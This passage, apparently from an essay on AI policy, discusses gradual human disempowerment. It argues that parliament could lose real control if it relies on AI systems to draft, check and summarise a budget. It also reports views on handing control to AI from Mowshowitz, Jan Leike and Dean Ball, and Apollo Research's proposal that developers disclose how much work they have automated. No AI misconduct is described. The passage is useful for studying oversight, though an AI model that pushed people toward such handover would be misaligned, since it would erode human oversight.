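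His distinction between tasks and government may also be hard to maintain. Suppose a finance minister lets one AI draft the budget, another check the draft, and a third summarise it for parliament. Each system only performs a task, and elected representatives cast every vote. But if nobody in parliament can judge the budget without these systems, the votes may decide very little. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way without anyone advocating handover.

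Mowshowitz thinks most developers know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better, a position he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks the known alternatives, except for not building superintelligence, are either worse or too unstable to last. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has disavowed what the policy analyst Dean Ball calls the "silent consensus" in favour of handover. Apollo Research wants developers to tell the government how much of the relevant work they have automated. Such reports could show whether people are reviewing a smaller share of decisions than before, though a person who approved every decision without understanding any of them would still count as being in charge.
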